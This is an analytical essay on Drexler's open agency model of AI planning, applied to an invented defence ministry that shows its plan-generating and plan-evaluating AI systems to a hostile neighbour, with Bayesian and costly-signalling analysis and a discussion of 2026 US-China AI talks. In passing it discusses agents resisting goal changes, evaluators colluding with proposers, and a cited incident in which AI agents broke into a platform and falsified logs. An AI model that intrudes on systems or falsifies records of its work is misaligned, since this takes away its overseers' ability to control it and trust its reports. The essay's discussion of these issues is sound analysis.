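# AI systems that propose and evaluate plans, shown to a rival state: intentions and real authority

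## Open agencies and the rival who inspects one

An open agency is an arrangement of AI systems and people in which no single system both makes a plan and acts on it. Some AI systems generate plans, others criticise and compare them, humans choose one, and further systems carry it out in limited steps. Eric Drexler proposed the idea in *The Open Agency Model* (2023) as an alternative to the unitary agent, which underlies much earlier thinking about AI risk. A unitary agent is one highly capable system that holds goals, plans how to reach them and acts on its plans.

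Drexler wanted to show how people could use very capable AI without losing control of it. A government that adopted his arrangement could also use it diplomatically by letting a hostile government inspect it. The way the parts fit together would strongly affect what the inspectors learned.

In an invented example, a defence ministry has to keep a strait open to shipping, and a hostile neighbour has the ships and missiles to close it. Each month the ministry gives this goal to its proposers, the AI systems that generate plans, and they return 60. Three evaluators, AI systems that criticise and score plans, then review all 60. One scores cost, one legality and one escalation risk, meaning the chance that a plan turns a stand-off into fighting. Five officials, the selectors, read the results and choose one plan. The state that runs the ministry is the host, and the neighbour that comes to inspect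 is the rival.

### From goal to action

The goal enters as a prompt, like the text a person types into a chatbot. Drexler uses the word broadly, so a prompt for a planning system may include budget limits, rough sketches and precedents for the sort of plan the user wants. The ministry's prompt might run to several pages and list the available ships, the money and the things the government refuses to do. If officials rewrite those pages, next month's plans change. A unitary agent has internal goals, and in the scenario that worries safety researchers, it has a reason to resist anyone who tries to change them. Researchers call a system that accepts correction "corrigible", and Drexler argues that a planner that takes its goal as an input has no goal of its own to defend.

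For the proposing stage Drexler drew on large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots. Such a model uses random numbers to produce many different outputs from one prompt, and its users throw most of them away. He thinks planning can work the same way. Discarding 59 plans out of 60 uses little of the ministry's computing time, and the systems that wrote the 59 have no stake in them. With a unitary agent there may be nothing to discard, because the agent develops its plan internally, possibly in a form that nobody can interpret, and the plan is in effect secret until the agent acts.

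Evaluators then compare the plans. Drexler asks for diverse, independent ways of comparing them, and in later writing he has planners compete to produce sharper critiques of one another as well as better options. (Whether evaluators would really oppose the proposers or might collude with them is disputed.) This stage gives officials a ranking, along with criticism meant to bring out problems and trade-offs that a busy person would miss. For example, a cheap plan might have a high escalation score because it sends patrol boats close to the neighbour's coast.

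Once the officials have chosen a plan, the work goes to agents with bounded tasks, each with a schedule, a budget and somebody to answer to. One might route patrols for a week and another arrange fuel. Separate monitors report what happened, and the ministry revises the plan accordingly. Drexler contrasts this with a dominant unitary agent, which performs its own actions, perhaps to overcome opposition, and may leave humans only one chance to get things right, when they set its goals. In *Role Architectures* (2023), a companion essay, he calls the crucial property fault tolerance. If little depends on any one proposal, score or action, people can get good results from models that usually do roughly what they want but occasionally make serious mistakes.

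He does not claim that every task should work this way. In tasks with fast decision cycles, such as driving and board games, a unitary agent may be both efficient and harmless. The model fits best where a job needs many skills over a long period, such as building a factory or developing a drug. The ministry's monthly plan is that kind of job, but a ship's defence against an incoming missile is not. A host could therefore show its rival the whole monthly process while the systems that react within seconds were housed elsewhere.

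This is an argument about design, and neither of the 2023 essays reports an experiment. The essays also rely on the observation that language models of the time did not seek goals of their own. Drexler granted that such models can readily act out agents, including deceptive and power-seeking ones, and developers have since built many systems that act with little supervision. In the later synthesis *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he answers that these newer "agentic" workflows still organise bounded tasks. He accepts that a system that persistently pursued an unlimited goal would tend to gather resources and protect itself, but he holds that designers can avoid building one and that capability alone does not produce such goals. Even if designers can avoid building such a system, a particular defence ministry may not have done so.

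### Roles, and who fills them

Drexler added a note to the model to prevent what he called a natural misconception. He wrote that the architecture describes roles and relationships but does not specify which systems fill the roles. Dividing the work among roles does not limit how capable each system can be, and large models of any level of capability could in principle perform any or all of the roles.

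In the ministry, then, the proposers and the three evaluators might all be one model under different prompts. Drexler counts this as an advantage, because adding a role may take no more than a new prompt, and a cross-check uses computing time where a human organisation would pay a salary. He sees no reason to give up the transparency and safety of separate roles just because a single model can do everything, since that model can help to design the roles and then fill them all. But a suspicious neighbour will notice that a chart of the ministry's roles doesn't show how capable the systems are or whether different systems fill the roles. And if the ministry can add a useful evaluator just by writing a prompt, it can add one that nobody listens to just as easily.

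The selector's role is the exception to this freedom. *Role Architectures* lists the stages as proposing, evaluating, selecting, enacting and updating, and says that "choice is a human function", which AI supports with evaluation and explanation. An arrangement in which software chose the highest-scoring plan and carried it out would therefore fall outside the model, even if it included many critics. Drexler points out that this division is old, since every large undertaking has involved people in roles much like these. A military staff that drafts several courses of action for a commander to choose from is one example. The similarly named Open Agency Architecture of David Dalrymple, a researcher who writes as "davidad", is a different proposal.

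### What an inspector could read

Suppose first that the host had put a unitary agent in charge of the strait and, improbably, was willing to give the rival a complete copy. The rival's inspectors would then have the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. They could run the copy and watch how it behaved in whatever situations they thought to try. But they could not look up its goal in the weights, and even if it behaved well in a hundred trials, they would learn little about any plan it had reason to hide.

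An open agency differs for the inspector because its parts have to pass things to each other. The systems that carry out a plan must be able to interpret it, so a person or a system has to write it down. Drexler adds that humans may be able to interpret it too, "with caveats", and that a poorly explained plan is a good candidate for rejection. One month at the ministry leaves a record of the goal prompt, 60 plans, 180 scores with their criticisms, and one choice. After a year the record holds 720 plans, 708 of which the officials turned down, and twelve decisions to compare with the evaluators' advice. It gives the inspector a view of how an opponent thinks about a contested stretch of water that few intelligence services ever get.

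The record has weak points, though, and some appear in Drexler's own essays. He says components could communicate in natural language or, more ambitiously, by exchanging neural representations designed to be explainable. If the host chose the second method, its rival would depend on tools to translate the messages, probably the host's own. He also says it may be hard to keep a system's long-term memory interpretable, so that people can audit it, because of trade-offs between safety and capability.

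A readable record can also be false. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide it by falsifying logs. Those agents were not an open agency, and nobody had told them to prepare records for a foreign inspector. Still, the case shows that AI systems can tamper with the records of their own work, and a ministry's human staff could do so deliberately.

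The host would be unlikely to open all its files, because the neighbour would learn from the 708 rejected plans which of its own weaknesses the ministry had spotted. Drexler's later synthesis covers such cases under "structured transparency", his term for negotiated arrangements that reveal particular facts and protect the remaining secrets. He has in mind states checking that others are not poised to strike. Opening the process by which a ministry chooses its plans would be an unusually revealing application of that idea.

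If the rival does get in, it has two questions to answer, and neither is about the quality of the AI.

A rival inspecting an open agency wants to know, among other things, whether the host is a restrained state, which would not exploit a decisive advantage, or an aggressive one, which would. Having evaluators for legality and escalation risk, and being willing to show them to an enemy, suggests restraint but does not prove it. An aggressive government also wants to know which of its plans might start a war before it is ready for one, and it may benefit from giving a friendly tour.

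The other question is whether the evaluators and officials decide anything. The declared structure is the set of roles, criteria and rules that the host says govern its decisions. The effective structure is the set of roles and channels that in fact determine what the ships do. The two may coincide, but the legality score might also reach the officials after the orders have gone out, or the five officials might approve whatever plan is at the top of the list. Judging the host's intentions partly depends on the answer, because an escalation evaluator whose scores change nothing is poor evidence that the host wants to avoid escalation.

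### What the United States and China have agreed

No agreement between states appears to open this kind of structure to inspection. The nearest thing in current diplomacy is the AI dialogue that the United States and China announced in September 2026, at the end of President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred term for AI, to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. The two countries also agreed to set up a communication channel for incidents. China's State Council used almost the same wording but called the talks the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. Neither quoted passage gives either government a right to examine how the other makes decisions.

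The White House gave no opening date for the incident channel, and according to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), it remained unclear which incidents would justify using it and what information each side would share. Paul Triolo, a technology-policy consultant who spoke to VOA, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. He said both governments would first need domestic rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He also expected the channel's durability to depend on how well it protected sensitive information. That protection would be harder in an inspection, because an inspector at the ministry would be reading plans the host still hoped to use, whereas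 a notification concerns something that has already gone wrong.

In November the talks moved somewhat closer to the question of who decides. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and "for keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology" (ChinaTechNews, *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on a rule for military AI that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

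The Chinese account is looser. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua, the state news agency, as reporting that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. The quoted line contains no rule about military operations.

At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump rejected any "globalist" regulation that might restrain AI, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. An inspection need not be regulation, but a government that takes this position seems unlikely to let foreign inspectors examine its planning. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, told a panel that the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship could support, though he thought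 the dialogue could still build some confidence.

The two militaries have also been talking, on matters closer to the example of the strait. According to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026), a working group met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss reducing the risk of unsafe encounters between their forces, and progress on a memorandum about preventing accidents has been slow. Such agreements govern how forces behave when they meet and don't cover how a ministry came to send them there.

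Bessent's rule about human involvement does apply to the ministry, since it concerns the selector, the one role that Drexler reserves for people. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has publicly explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. The two governments have also yet to decide which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough. Five officials who argue over the 60 plans for a week and send half of them back would count as involved, but on a generous reading so would five who sign the top plan on the list without opening it.

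## What the visible structure says about a state's intentions

According to what the ministry shows the neighbour, the evaluators score every plan, the five officials choose one, and no ship sails on any other authority. Even if the neighbour believes all of this, it still has to work out what it tells it about the ministry's intentions, and "intentions" can refer to several things.

A state's "intentions" can mean the goals of the people who write the prompts, the tendencies of the AI components, or the state's future conduct, such as where its ships will be next year and whether they will shoot. These can differ. A model may lean towards or away from force regardless of what anyone has asked for, so cautious officials may be using one that proposes force too readily, and an aggressive government may be using one that tends to avoid it. In either case, new officials may take over while the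 rival state is still studying the system.

### Goals, tendencies and future conduct

Scholars of international relations usually use "intentions" to mean something close to future conduct. In *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* (*International Security*, 2015), political scientist Sebastian Rosato defines them as a state's plans for threatening or using force over the medium to long term. He thinks others can infer little about a state's intentions from its goals. A government that wants only security may plan to achieve it peacefully or by eliminating its rivals. The ministry's goal of keeping the strait open is similarly ambiguous, because patrols would serve it, but so would seizing the coast where the neighbour keeps its missiles.

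Yarhi-Milo (2013), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, also separates intentions from motives, and she sorts adversaries into expansionist, opportunistic and status quo states. Opportunistic states are the hardest for an inspector to identify. Such a state would like the distribution of power to change in its favour but does not actively seek the change. It may hold plans for seizing an opportunity and leave them unused for as long as it expects to lose a lot by acting. In most months its files would look much like those of a status quo state.

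The tendencies of the AI components are easier to isolate. In each crisis simulation in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a single language model plays every nation, which lets the researchers compare models under the same conditions. A tendency that appears whichever nation the model plays probably comes from the model. The researchers tested commercial models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and did not claim to have proved how private military systems behave. They did think it plausible that the risks would persist after retraining for military use.

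The neighbour could give the ministry's model, or the nearest public equivalent, a neutral prompt about a contested strait and count how often it proposes an attack. Only a difference between that count and the ministry's record could be evidence about the officials. Without this baseline, the neighbour is likely to blame the government for its software's tendencies. Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions* says people tend to assume intention where none exists, and cites research suggesting that security experts may be less forgiving of a mistake by an AI-directed system than of a human one.

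The visible structure helps least in judging a state's future conduct. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine how the United States might convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. One obstacle is what they call the type shift problem. Theories of signalling usually treat a state's willingness to exploit an advantage as fixed, but it can change when officials are replaced or change their minds, perhaps especially when dominance comes within reach. Even a fully accurate record of the ministry's last twelve decisions may therefore not show what it will do in the future.

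### From divided roles to peaceful purposes

A hopeful inspector might reason that the host divides the roles of proposing, evaluating and choosing plans, that this division constrains what gets done, that the constraints exclude hostile plans, and that the host is therefore not hostile.

An inspector can check that the host separates the role of proposing plans from that of evaluating them. This proves little by itself, since some military staffs that divided the roles in much the same way planned wars of conquest. The division constrains what the host does only if the evaluators' verdicts affect its decisions. Even if they do, it doesn't follow that the evaluators reject hostile plans, because that depends on their criteria, which a chart of roles doesn't show.

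Suppose the ministry replaces its three evaluators with ones that score how quickly a plan would put troops on the far shore, how many of the host's own soldiers would die, and how likely the neighbour's allies are to intervene. The roles remain separate, the evaluators regularly reject the proposers' favourite plans, and the officials send back 59 plans out of 60. The one they keep is an excellent invasion plan, because an evaluator with full authority caught the errors that would have made the conquest fail. Open agency has no bearing on whether the people in charge want something decent. Drexler allowed for this when he wrote that threat models for a world of open agencies must include dangerous agents under human direction as well as autonomous ones.

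An inspector could at least report criteria as openly hostile as these, but is more likely to find criteria that don't mention the rival, like the ministry's original three. The cost evaluator counts the host's money. The legality evaluator may apply the host's own law, and if under that law the whole strait belongs to the host, a blockade could pass. The escalation-risk criterion looks more promising because it penalises plans that could start a fight, but that risk depends partly on whether the rival can fight back.

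Suppose the host is considering a plan to occupy some islets that its neighbour holds in the strait. This year the escalation evaluator rates the plan's risk at nine out of ten because of the neighbour's missiles, and the officials drop it. Over the winter the host acquires a way to blind the missiles. Next year the same evaluator, with the same prompt, rates the same plan at two. The criteria and the organisation chart haven't changed, but the constraint is gone. This is a small version of what Patell and Guest call the power shift problem: how a state behaves while others can constrain it may be a poor guide to how it would behave with far more power.

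A criterion that protects the neighbour by name, such as an instruction to reject any plan that puts forces on its territory, would hold up better because it doesn't weaken as the host grows stronger. Patell and Guest suggest something close to this: writing respect for other states' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how an AI system should behave. They think this would carry some information even if officials could get round it fairly easily. They also warn that training a model to follow its specification sometimes fails, and that anyone with access to the model's weights can cheaply undo some of the training. In an open agency, the government could put the instruction in an evaluator's prompt, where an inspector could read it and look for plans rejected because of it, though the government could still delete it.

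Even when the constraints exclude hostile plans, the host may still be hostile. Rosato (2015), in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, rejects arguments that infer a state's intentions from its domestic characteristics. One of them holds that democracies have peaceful intentions because antiwar publics constrain their leaders. Rosato replies that leaders have privileged access to information and authority over security policy, and use both to get the policies they prefer. The ministry's officials have similar advantages, since they write the goal prompt and probably decide which intelligence reports the evaluators receive. An escalation evaluator that isn't given reports of the neighbour's new submarine will approve plans it would otherwise have marked down.

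Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2016) dispute Rosato's argument in *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* But much of the disagreement matters less here than it seems to, because Rosato is concerned with whether great powers can reach *confident* conclusions about one another, and a rival may not need confidence. Patell and Guest point out that an adversary may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the other state will get one, and that it would use one to destroy its rivals. Given such doubts, a modestly more favourable estimate of the other state's intentions might be enough to keep the adversary from striking first. A visible structure could therefore be useful if it shifted the rival's estimate, and the size of the shift would depend on how much the ministry let the rival see.

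### What each further disclosure adds

Analysts can use Bayes' theorem to work out how much a piece of evidence should change their view of a state's intentions. In *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, Jack Zlotnick, who worked on the method as a CIA analyst, explains how the agency's researchers tried out the rule R = P × L. P is the odds of one hypothesis against another before new evidence arrives, and R is the odds afterwards. L, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more probable the evidence is if the first hypothesis is true than if the second is. In his example, a foreign army moves to a border. If the move is twice as likely when war is imminent as when it is not, L is two and the odds of war double. Evidence that is equally likely either way has an L of one and leaves the odds unchanged.

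The ministry could open its files in stages, and at each stage the neighbour could ask how different the files would look if the host state were aggressive rather than restrained.

**The role diagram** has an L of about one, because both kinds of host would want proposers, critics and somebody in charge. It can still be worth showing, since it can help a neighbour interpret an incident, though not judge the government's intentions. Just Security calls on national security officials to tell allies and adversaries how they have divided work between people and machines. A neighbour that knows a person approves every patrol route will be less likely to mistake a deliberate manoeuvre for a software fault, or the reverse.

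**The evaluation criteria** are more informative, because they show which consequences the host has decided to count. The neighbour would look for hostile criteria, for any that protect it by name, and for those that would loosen if the balance of power changed. It would also want to know when each clause was added or removed. A clause protecting its territory is better evidence if it has survived several changes of minister than if it was added just before an inspection, and the removal of a clause is a reason to ask what happened at the time. Patell and Guest propose that governments monitor and audit the removal of such guarantees and use a public process for changing them.

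**The goal prompts** come closest to the goals of the people in charge. "Keep the strait open to shipping" and "restore control of the strait" are different instructions, and twelve monthly versions would show how the wording changed. But a minister can keep an aggressive purpose out of a prompt as well as a speech, even though an AI system has to work from what it is given, while a human staff may know what he means without being told. If his proposers return 60 varied plans for keeping the strait open, one will probably involve taking the coast, and he can pick it without having asked for an invasion.

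The selected plans are therefore more informative than anything in the prompts. The neighbour can already see some of the results by watching the patrol boats, but the files would add the conditions attached to each plan and the steps that were meant to come next. The plans are a weaker guide to situations that haven't arisen yet. The essay *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, which is about bargaining between AI agents, warns that being able to interpret an agent's decisions does not by itself let an outsider simulate or verify what the agent will do in a specific bargaining situation. Similarly, inspectors might understand twelve routine months completely and still have no idea what the same five officials would do in a blockade.

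The rejected plans, with the reasons for rejecting them, show what limits the host observed and why. A rival is also more likely to misread them than anything else the host discloses.

### Attack options that nobody chose

Military planning systems routinely produce attack options, whichever state uses them. Any planner that searches widely for ways to keep a strait open will include destroying the missiles that threaten it among the options. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026), a paper on software that drafts military plans, describes crisis simulations in which language models generated and evaluated alternative attack and response strategies to analyse escalation and limit damage.

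The presence of an attack option, such as a surprise strike on the neighbour's missile batteries, proves little about a state's intentions. In a hypothetical case, a restrained host's proposers generate this option in 90% of months and an aggressive host's in 95%. The restrained host selects it in 5% of months, perhaps in answer to some provocation, and the aggressive host in 40%.

| What the neighbour finds in one month's file | Restrained host | Aggressive host | Effect on the odds of aggression |
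|---|---|---|---|
| An attack option among the 60 plans | 90% | 95% | × 1.06 |
| No attack option among the 60 plans | 10% | 5% | × 0.5 |
| An attack option selected | 5% | 40% | × 8 |
| No attack option selected | 95% | 60% | × 0.63 |

If the neighbour starts with a 20% estimate that the ministry is aggressive, finding an attack option among the proposals raises that estimate to about 21%, while finding that the officials selected one raises it to 67%. Even a strike proposal every month for a year would multiply the odds by only 1.9, and that figure is too high because the months are not independent. A model given nearly the same prompt twelve times will tend to repeat itself, and Zlotnick warns that the value of each new item depends on the pattern of evidence before it.

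The same caution applies to months in which no attack is selected. On these figures, twelve such months would cut the odds of aggression to about 1/250 of what they were, but only if aggressive states chose at random each month. An opportunistic state may select nothing for ten years and then select a strike in the week when the neighbour's radar fails. Until that week it would select attack options no more often than a restrained state does, so its quiet months would be almost no evidence of restraint. Old evidence also loses its value, as Zlotnick observes of the Soviet assurances in the summer of 1962 that military aid to Cuba was purely defensive. A government may change its mind even after giving an honest assurance.

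In practice, a file with no attack options should make an inspector suspicious, although it counts as mild evidence of restraint in the table's second row. If aggressive hosts, and only they, removed the attack options before inspections in one month out of five, their files would lack them in 24% of months, against 10% for restrained hosts. The absence would then multiply the odds of aggression by 2.4. A host that presented 60 gentle plans to look peaceful could easily look more aggressive instead.

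An inspector can treat the absence of hostile signs as credible evidence of benign intentions to the extent that such signs are difficult to hide. Yoder and Spaniel (2022) argue this in *Costly Concealment*, using a formal model of a hostile state that keeps up a friendly front while it makes its real policy in secret. Secrecy makes the policy worse, because the state has to monitor its own people and restrict what they tell each other. The paper illustrates the argument with German reassurances in the July Crisis of 1914. At the ministry, the question is whether officials could remove an attack option without spoiling the comparison of plans that they rely on. Deleting a few entries from a file would be easy. Keeping a strike plan from the evaluators altogether would weaken it, since nobody would have criticised it, unless the ministry ran a second process out of sight.

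The reasons for rejecting a plan should also help a rival judge a state's intentions. Two files may each contain a rejected strike on the missile batteries. In one, the officials wrote that the strike would be an unprovoked attack on a country they were at peace with. In the other, they wrote that the aircraft would not be ready until spring. The second reason is what one would expect from an opportunistic state, which gives up its aims only while pursuing them is too difficult or risky. Most readers would find it chilling, though they might be misreading it.

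### War Plan Red

Between the world wars the United States had a plan for war with the British Empire. The historian John Major's *War Plan Red* describes it as one of a set of plans that Washington labelled by colour, with Orange for Japan, Green for Mexico and Red for Britain. Army planners began work in earnest in December 1925, Washington approved the plan in the early summer of 1930, and the final text came out in February 1931. The plan called for invading Canada on several fronts, and its ultimate objective was "the expulsion of Red from North and South America" and the elimination of Britain as a strong competitor in foreign trade.

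A British inspector would have found worse in the plan's details. According to Shockley (2019), in *U.S. and Canada Prepare for War Against … Each Other?*, a post by an archivist at the US National Archives, the planners thought the United States would benefit if Canada gave up neutrality and sided with Britain, because the Americans "would be free to employ her greatly superior man-power in overrunning CRIMSON", the code name for Canada. In the winter of 1935–36 the US First Army simulated the ground campaign against Halifax.

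None of this planning reflected an intention to go to war with Britain. In February 1928, with planning well under way, an army spokesman wrote that such a war seemed "highly improbable in the near future". He thought the exercise worthwhile because only British sea power could carry an attack to the United States, and because Canada lay so close to American industry. Major thinks Red was little more than a theoretical test of the War Department's scheme for mobilising more than four million men. The Chief of Staff declared the plan obsolete in October 1936, and in 1939 a senior naval planner called it "largely useless work".

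The reasons on file would have misled an inspector too. The planners had wanted to seize Halifax by sea, and they effectively dropped the expedition after the army's own intelligence director advised that the Royal Navy would already be there to meet it. Like "not until spring", this objection was about whether the attack would work, not whether it would be wrong. Their task assumed that their country was already at war with Britain, so only practical objections were relevant. A reason for rejecting a plan is therefore informative about a state's intentions only if the people who gave it were free to reject the war. To find out whether they were, the inspector has to check whether the prompt assumed a war.

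At the ministry, the count of selected plans should include only those that officials have sent, with a date and a budget, to the systems that carry them out, not every plan they have approved. Washington approved War Plan Red and then shelved it. On the invented figures, a rival who treated that approval as a selection would have multiplied the odds of American aggression by eight, although nobody was planning to start the war.

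Generalising from a war that never came is risky, because Orange was a plan of the same family, and the United States and Japan did fight. From the files alone, a foreign reader might have had trouble telling which of the two plans to worry about. The position of the fleet was a better guide, since the navy kept it on the Pacific coast to deter Japan, which it regarded as the main enemy. Other countries made contingency plans too. Shockley notes that in 1921 Canada's director of military operations helped create a scheme for counter-attacks on American targets.

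AI proposers weaken the evidence further. War Plan Red occupied trained officers for more than four years, so a British analyst could at least have argued that nobody puts that much effort into a war they don't expect. At the ministry, an attack option is one of 60 plans that arrive every month, and it takes almost no effort to produce.

A rival's leaders may not reason this way. Yarhi-Milo studied how American and British decision-makers judged Soviet and Nazi intentions, using more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports. She found that leaders often give more weight to vivid information, such as their impressions of a foreign leader they have met, than to more reliable signs that demand more sacrifice from the rival. She also found that leaders who start out hawkish are likely to explain away reassuring evidence. She counts doctrinal manuals among the colourless material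 that leaders neglect, but a plan that names the reader's own harbours is vivid. Wilson Quarterly's *Too Much Information* summarises work by Bernard Finel and Kristin Lord on seven international crises in which neither side wanted war, from the War of 1812 to the Sino-Soviet border dispute of 1969. Four of them led to war, and the two scholars concluded that openness does not usually improve the chances of peace. The neighbour's inspectors might therefore do well to show their minister the monthly counts well before the strike plan, which maps his missile batteries.

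## What a state signals by agreeing to show its structure

The ministry's agreement to let the neighbour's inspectors in is evidence about the host's intentions, separate from anything in the files. The neighbour can weigh it with the same rule, which requires estimating how often a restrained host would agree and how often an aggressive one would.

Suppose the neighbour initially thinks there is a 40% chance that the host is aggressive. It also thinks that 80% of restrained hosts would agree to show their system's structure if asked, and 60% of aggressive ones. Among 100 such hosts, 48 of the 60 restrained ones and 24 of the 40 aggressive ones would agree. A host that agrees is therefore aggressive in 24 cases out of 72, or 33%, so agreeing barely changes the neighbour's estimate. If only 10% of aggressive hosts would agree, the estimate would fall to 4 in 52, or about 8%.

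The invitation is the same in both cases, but an aggressive host in the ministry's place would have behaved differently in each. The neighbour can only infer this from what such a host stands to gain and lose.

The neighbour also has to avoid counting the same evidence twice. An aggressive host that invites inspectors probably expects its files to pass, so its files will look better than those of aggressive hosts in general. In the earlier example, aggressive hosts selected an attack option in 40% of months. Among those willing to be inspected, the figure might be 5%, the same as for restrained hosts. A year of files showing no such selection would then add nothing to what the neighbour had already learned from the invitation.

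### Four ways to pay for a signal

In *The Logic of Images in International Relations*, first published in 1970, Jervis (1988) distinguished signals from indices. A signal, such as a diplomatic note, is a statement or action whose meaning depends on an understanding between sender and receiver, and a deceiver can send it as easily as an honest state. An index is a statement or action that observers believe is tied to the state's real capabilities or intentions, so it is harder to fake. The ministry's invitation is a signal, while a year of plans that its officials actually relied on would be an index. A state can still tamper with an index once it knows who is watching.

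Later scholars have mostly tied a signal's credibility to its cost. As Yarhi-Milo explains their reasoning, an action that costs nothing gives an observer no credible information, because benign and malign states could equally well take it. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, points out that a signal can be credible even if it costs an honest sender nothing, as long as it would be costly for a sender with different goals.

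Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, described two ways for leaders to make a signal costly. They can sink costs by doing something expensive up front, such as mobilising troops, or they can tie their own hands by creating a penalty they suffer only if they fail to follow through. The usual penalty is an "audience cost", punishment by a public that dislikes leaders who break their word. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noted that these two kinds of cost differ both in when the state incurs the cost and in whether it depends on what the state does later, and combined the two distinctions to get four kinds.

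| Kind of cost | When the state pays | An example between states | What it might be at the ministry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | At once, whatever it does later | Building a nuclear base in an ally's country | Secrets the inspectors learn on their first visit |
| Installment | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining the base | New plans shown every month |
| Tied hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | A public commitment | Disgrace if ships sail without the declared review |
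| Reducible | At once, but it can earn the cost back | Bomb shelters, which make a later war less costly | Computers kept abroad, which it loses if it attacks |

Letting a neighbour inspect an open agency mostly combines the first three. The sunk part is real, because the neighbour cannot unlearn which of its own weaknesses the ministry has spotted. The installment part is less certain. Quek expects receivers to discount future costs, and to discount them further if the sender might stop paying. A ministry that promises five years of visits can expel the inspectors after one. Regular visits still have an advantage over a single tour, because expelling the inspectors would alarm the neighbour.

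A penalty for breaking a public promise is harder to arrange. If the ministry promised that no ship would sail without an evaluated plan and a human choice, and then seized the islets without following that procedure, its own public might well approve. Yoder reports experiments in which such penalties, known as audience costs, were weaker for assurances than for threats, or did not appear at all. Patell and Guest cite a survey experiment in which audience costs could make assurances credible, but they expect internal rules on how a government uses AI to create only minor audience costs, through the difficulty of getting round a published procedure.

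*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, applies all four kinds of costly signal to AI. It counts sustained verification of AI systems as an installment cost and investment in more interpretable models as a reducible one. The neighbour learns little from that investment, because a ministry that pays extra for planning systems whose reasoning people can follow will earn the money back by catching more mistakes, whether the plans are for patrols or for an invasion. To separate restrained hosts from aggressive ones, a cost has to be one that only a restrained host can recover.

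Patell and Guest suggest an arrangement that comes closer. A state could house many of its AI chips in a country it has little control over and use them remotely. The host country could then seize or destroy the chips if the state broke its commitment. The ministry might run its evaluators this way. But a state that had already gained a great deal from AI might not mind losing the chips, and an aggressive one might take them back by force.

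The ministry's invitation mixes several costs, so a formal result from Slantchev's *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (2005) is relevant. Mobilising an army sinks costs and also ties the state's hands, because it raises the chance of winning a war. In earlier models with only one of these effects, bluffing could not occur in equilibrium, a stable outcome in which neither side would gain by changing its behaviour. Slantchev combined the two effects and found that it could.

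Quek also tested how people respond to the four kinds of cost. In December 2017, 1,707 American adults read about Country X, which threatens Country Z with war over a piece of territory. Each participant learned about one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale, and rated from 0 to 6 how likely X was to carry out the threat. With sunk costs, the average rating was 3.42 at a cost of 0, 2.99 at 2 and 4.27 at 10. Tied hands and installment costs showed a similar pattern, in which a cost of 2 was no more convincing than a cost of 0. Only reducible costs raised the average rating at both levels, from 3.11 at 0 to 4.04 at 2 and 4.95 at 10.

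On this evidence, a token gesture such as handing over the role diagram might achieve no more than a friendly speech. However, the participants were judging threats between unnamed countries, and Yoder argues that assurances are systematically harder to make credible. In *The Price of Peace*, Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019) observe that the standard models tend to assume the meaning of costly signals is obvious, but real recipients interpret them according to their own habits. Yarhi-Milo (*In the Eye of the Beholder*) found that intelligence organisations, unlike the leaders they serve, typically concentrate on the adversary's military inventory. The neighbour's intelligence service might therefore give the invitation little weight and continue to focus on military forces.

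### Why an aggressive host would pay as well

Patell and Guest adapted Fearon's model to a state on its way to a decisive strategic advantage, which would let it get what it wants from every other state and keep that position. Suppose the ministry's government expects AI to give it such an advantage over the neighbour.

The game has three steps. The host, which knows whether it is restrained or aggressive, chooses how much to spend on a signal of restraint. The neighbour sees the signal and decides whether to start a preventive war, which lowers each side's payoff by 10. If there is no war, the host gains its advantage and chooses whether to exploit it. Exploiting it adds 50 to an aggressive host's payoff and nothing to a restrained host's, and it lowers the neighbour's payoff by 40.

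Suppose the signal is a sunk cost, and the neighbour trusts any host that bears it and attacks any host that doesn't. A restrained host would bear a cost of up to 10, because it would lose 10 in the war. An aggressive host would avoid the same loss and go on to gain 50, so it would bear up to 60. Any cost high enough to deter the aggressive host would also deter the restrained one, so the neighbour can't use a sunk cost to tell them apart. Installment costs fail for the same reason, because the host bears them whether or not it later attacks.

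Tied hands can protect the neighbour without revealing which kind of host it faces. If exploiting the advantage brought a penalty of more than 50, even an aggressive host would leave it unused, and both kinds of host would accept the commitment. Reducible costs protect the neighbour under the same condition. Patell and Guest also found that these two kinds of cost can sometimes reveal which kind of host the neighbour faces, but only where an aggressive host would rather fight at once than leave its advantage unused.

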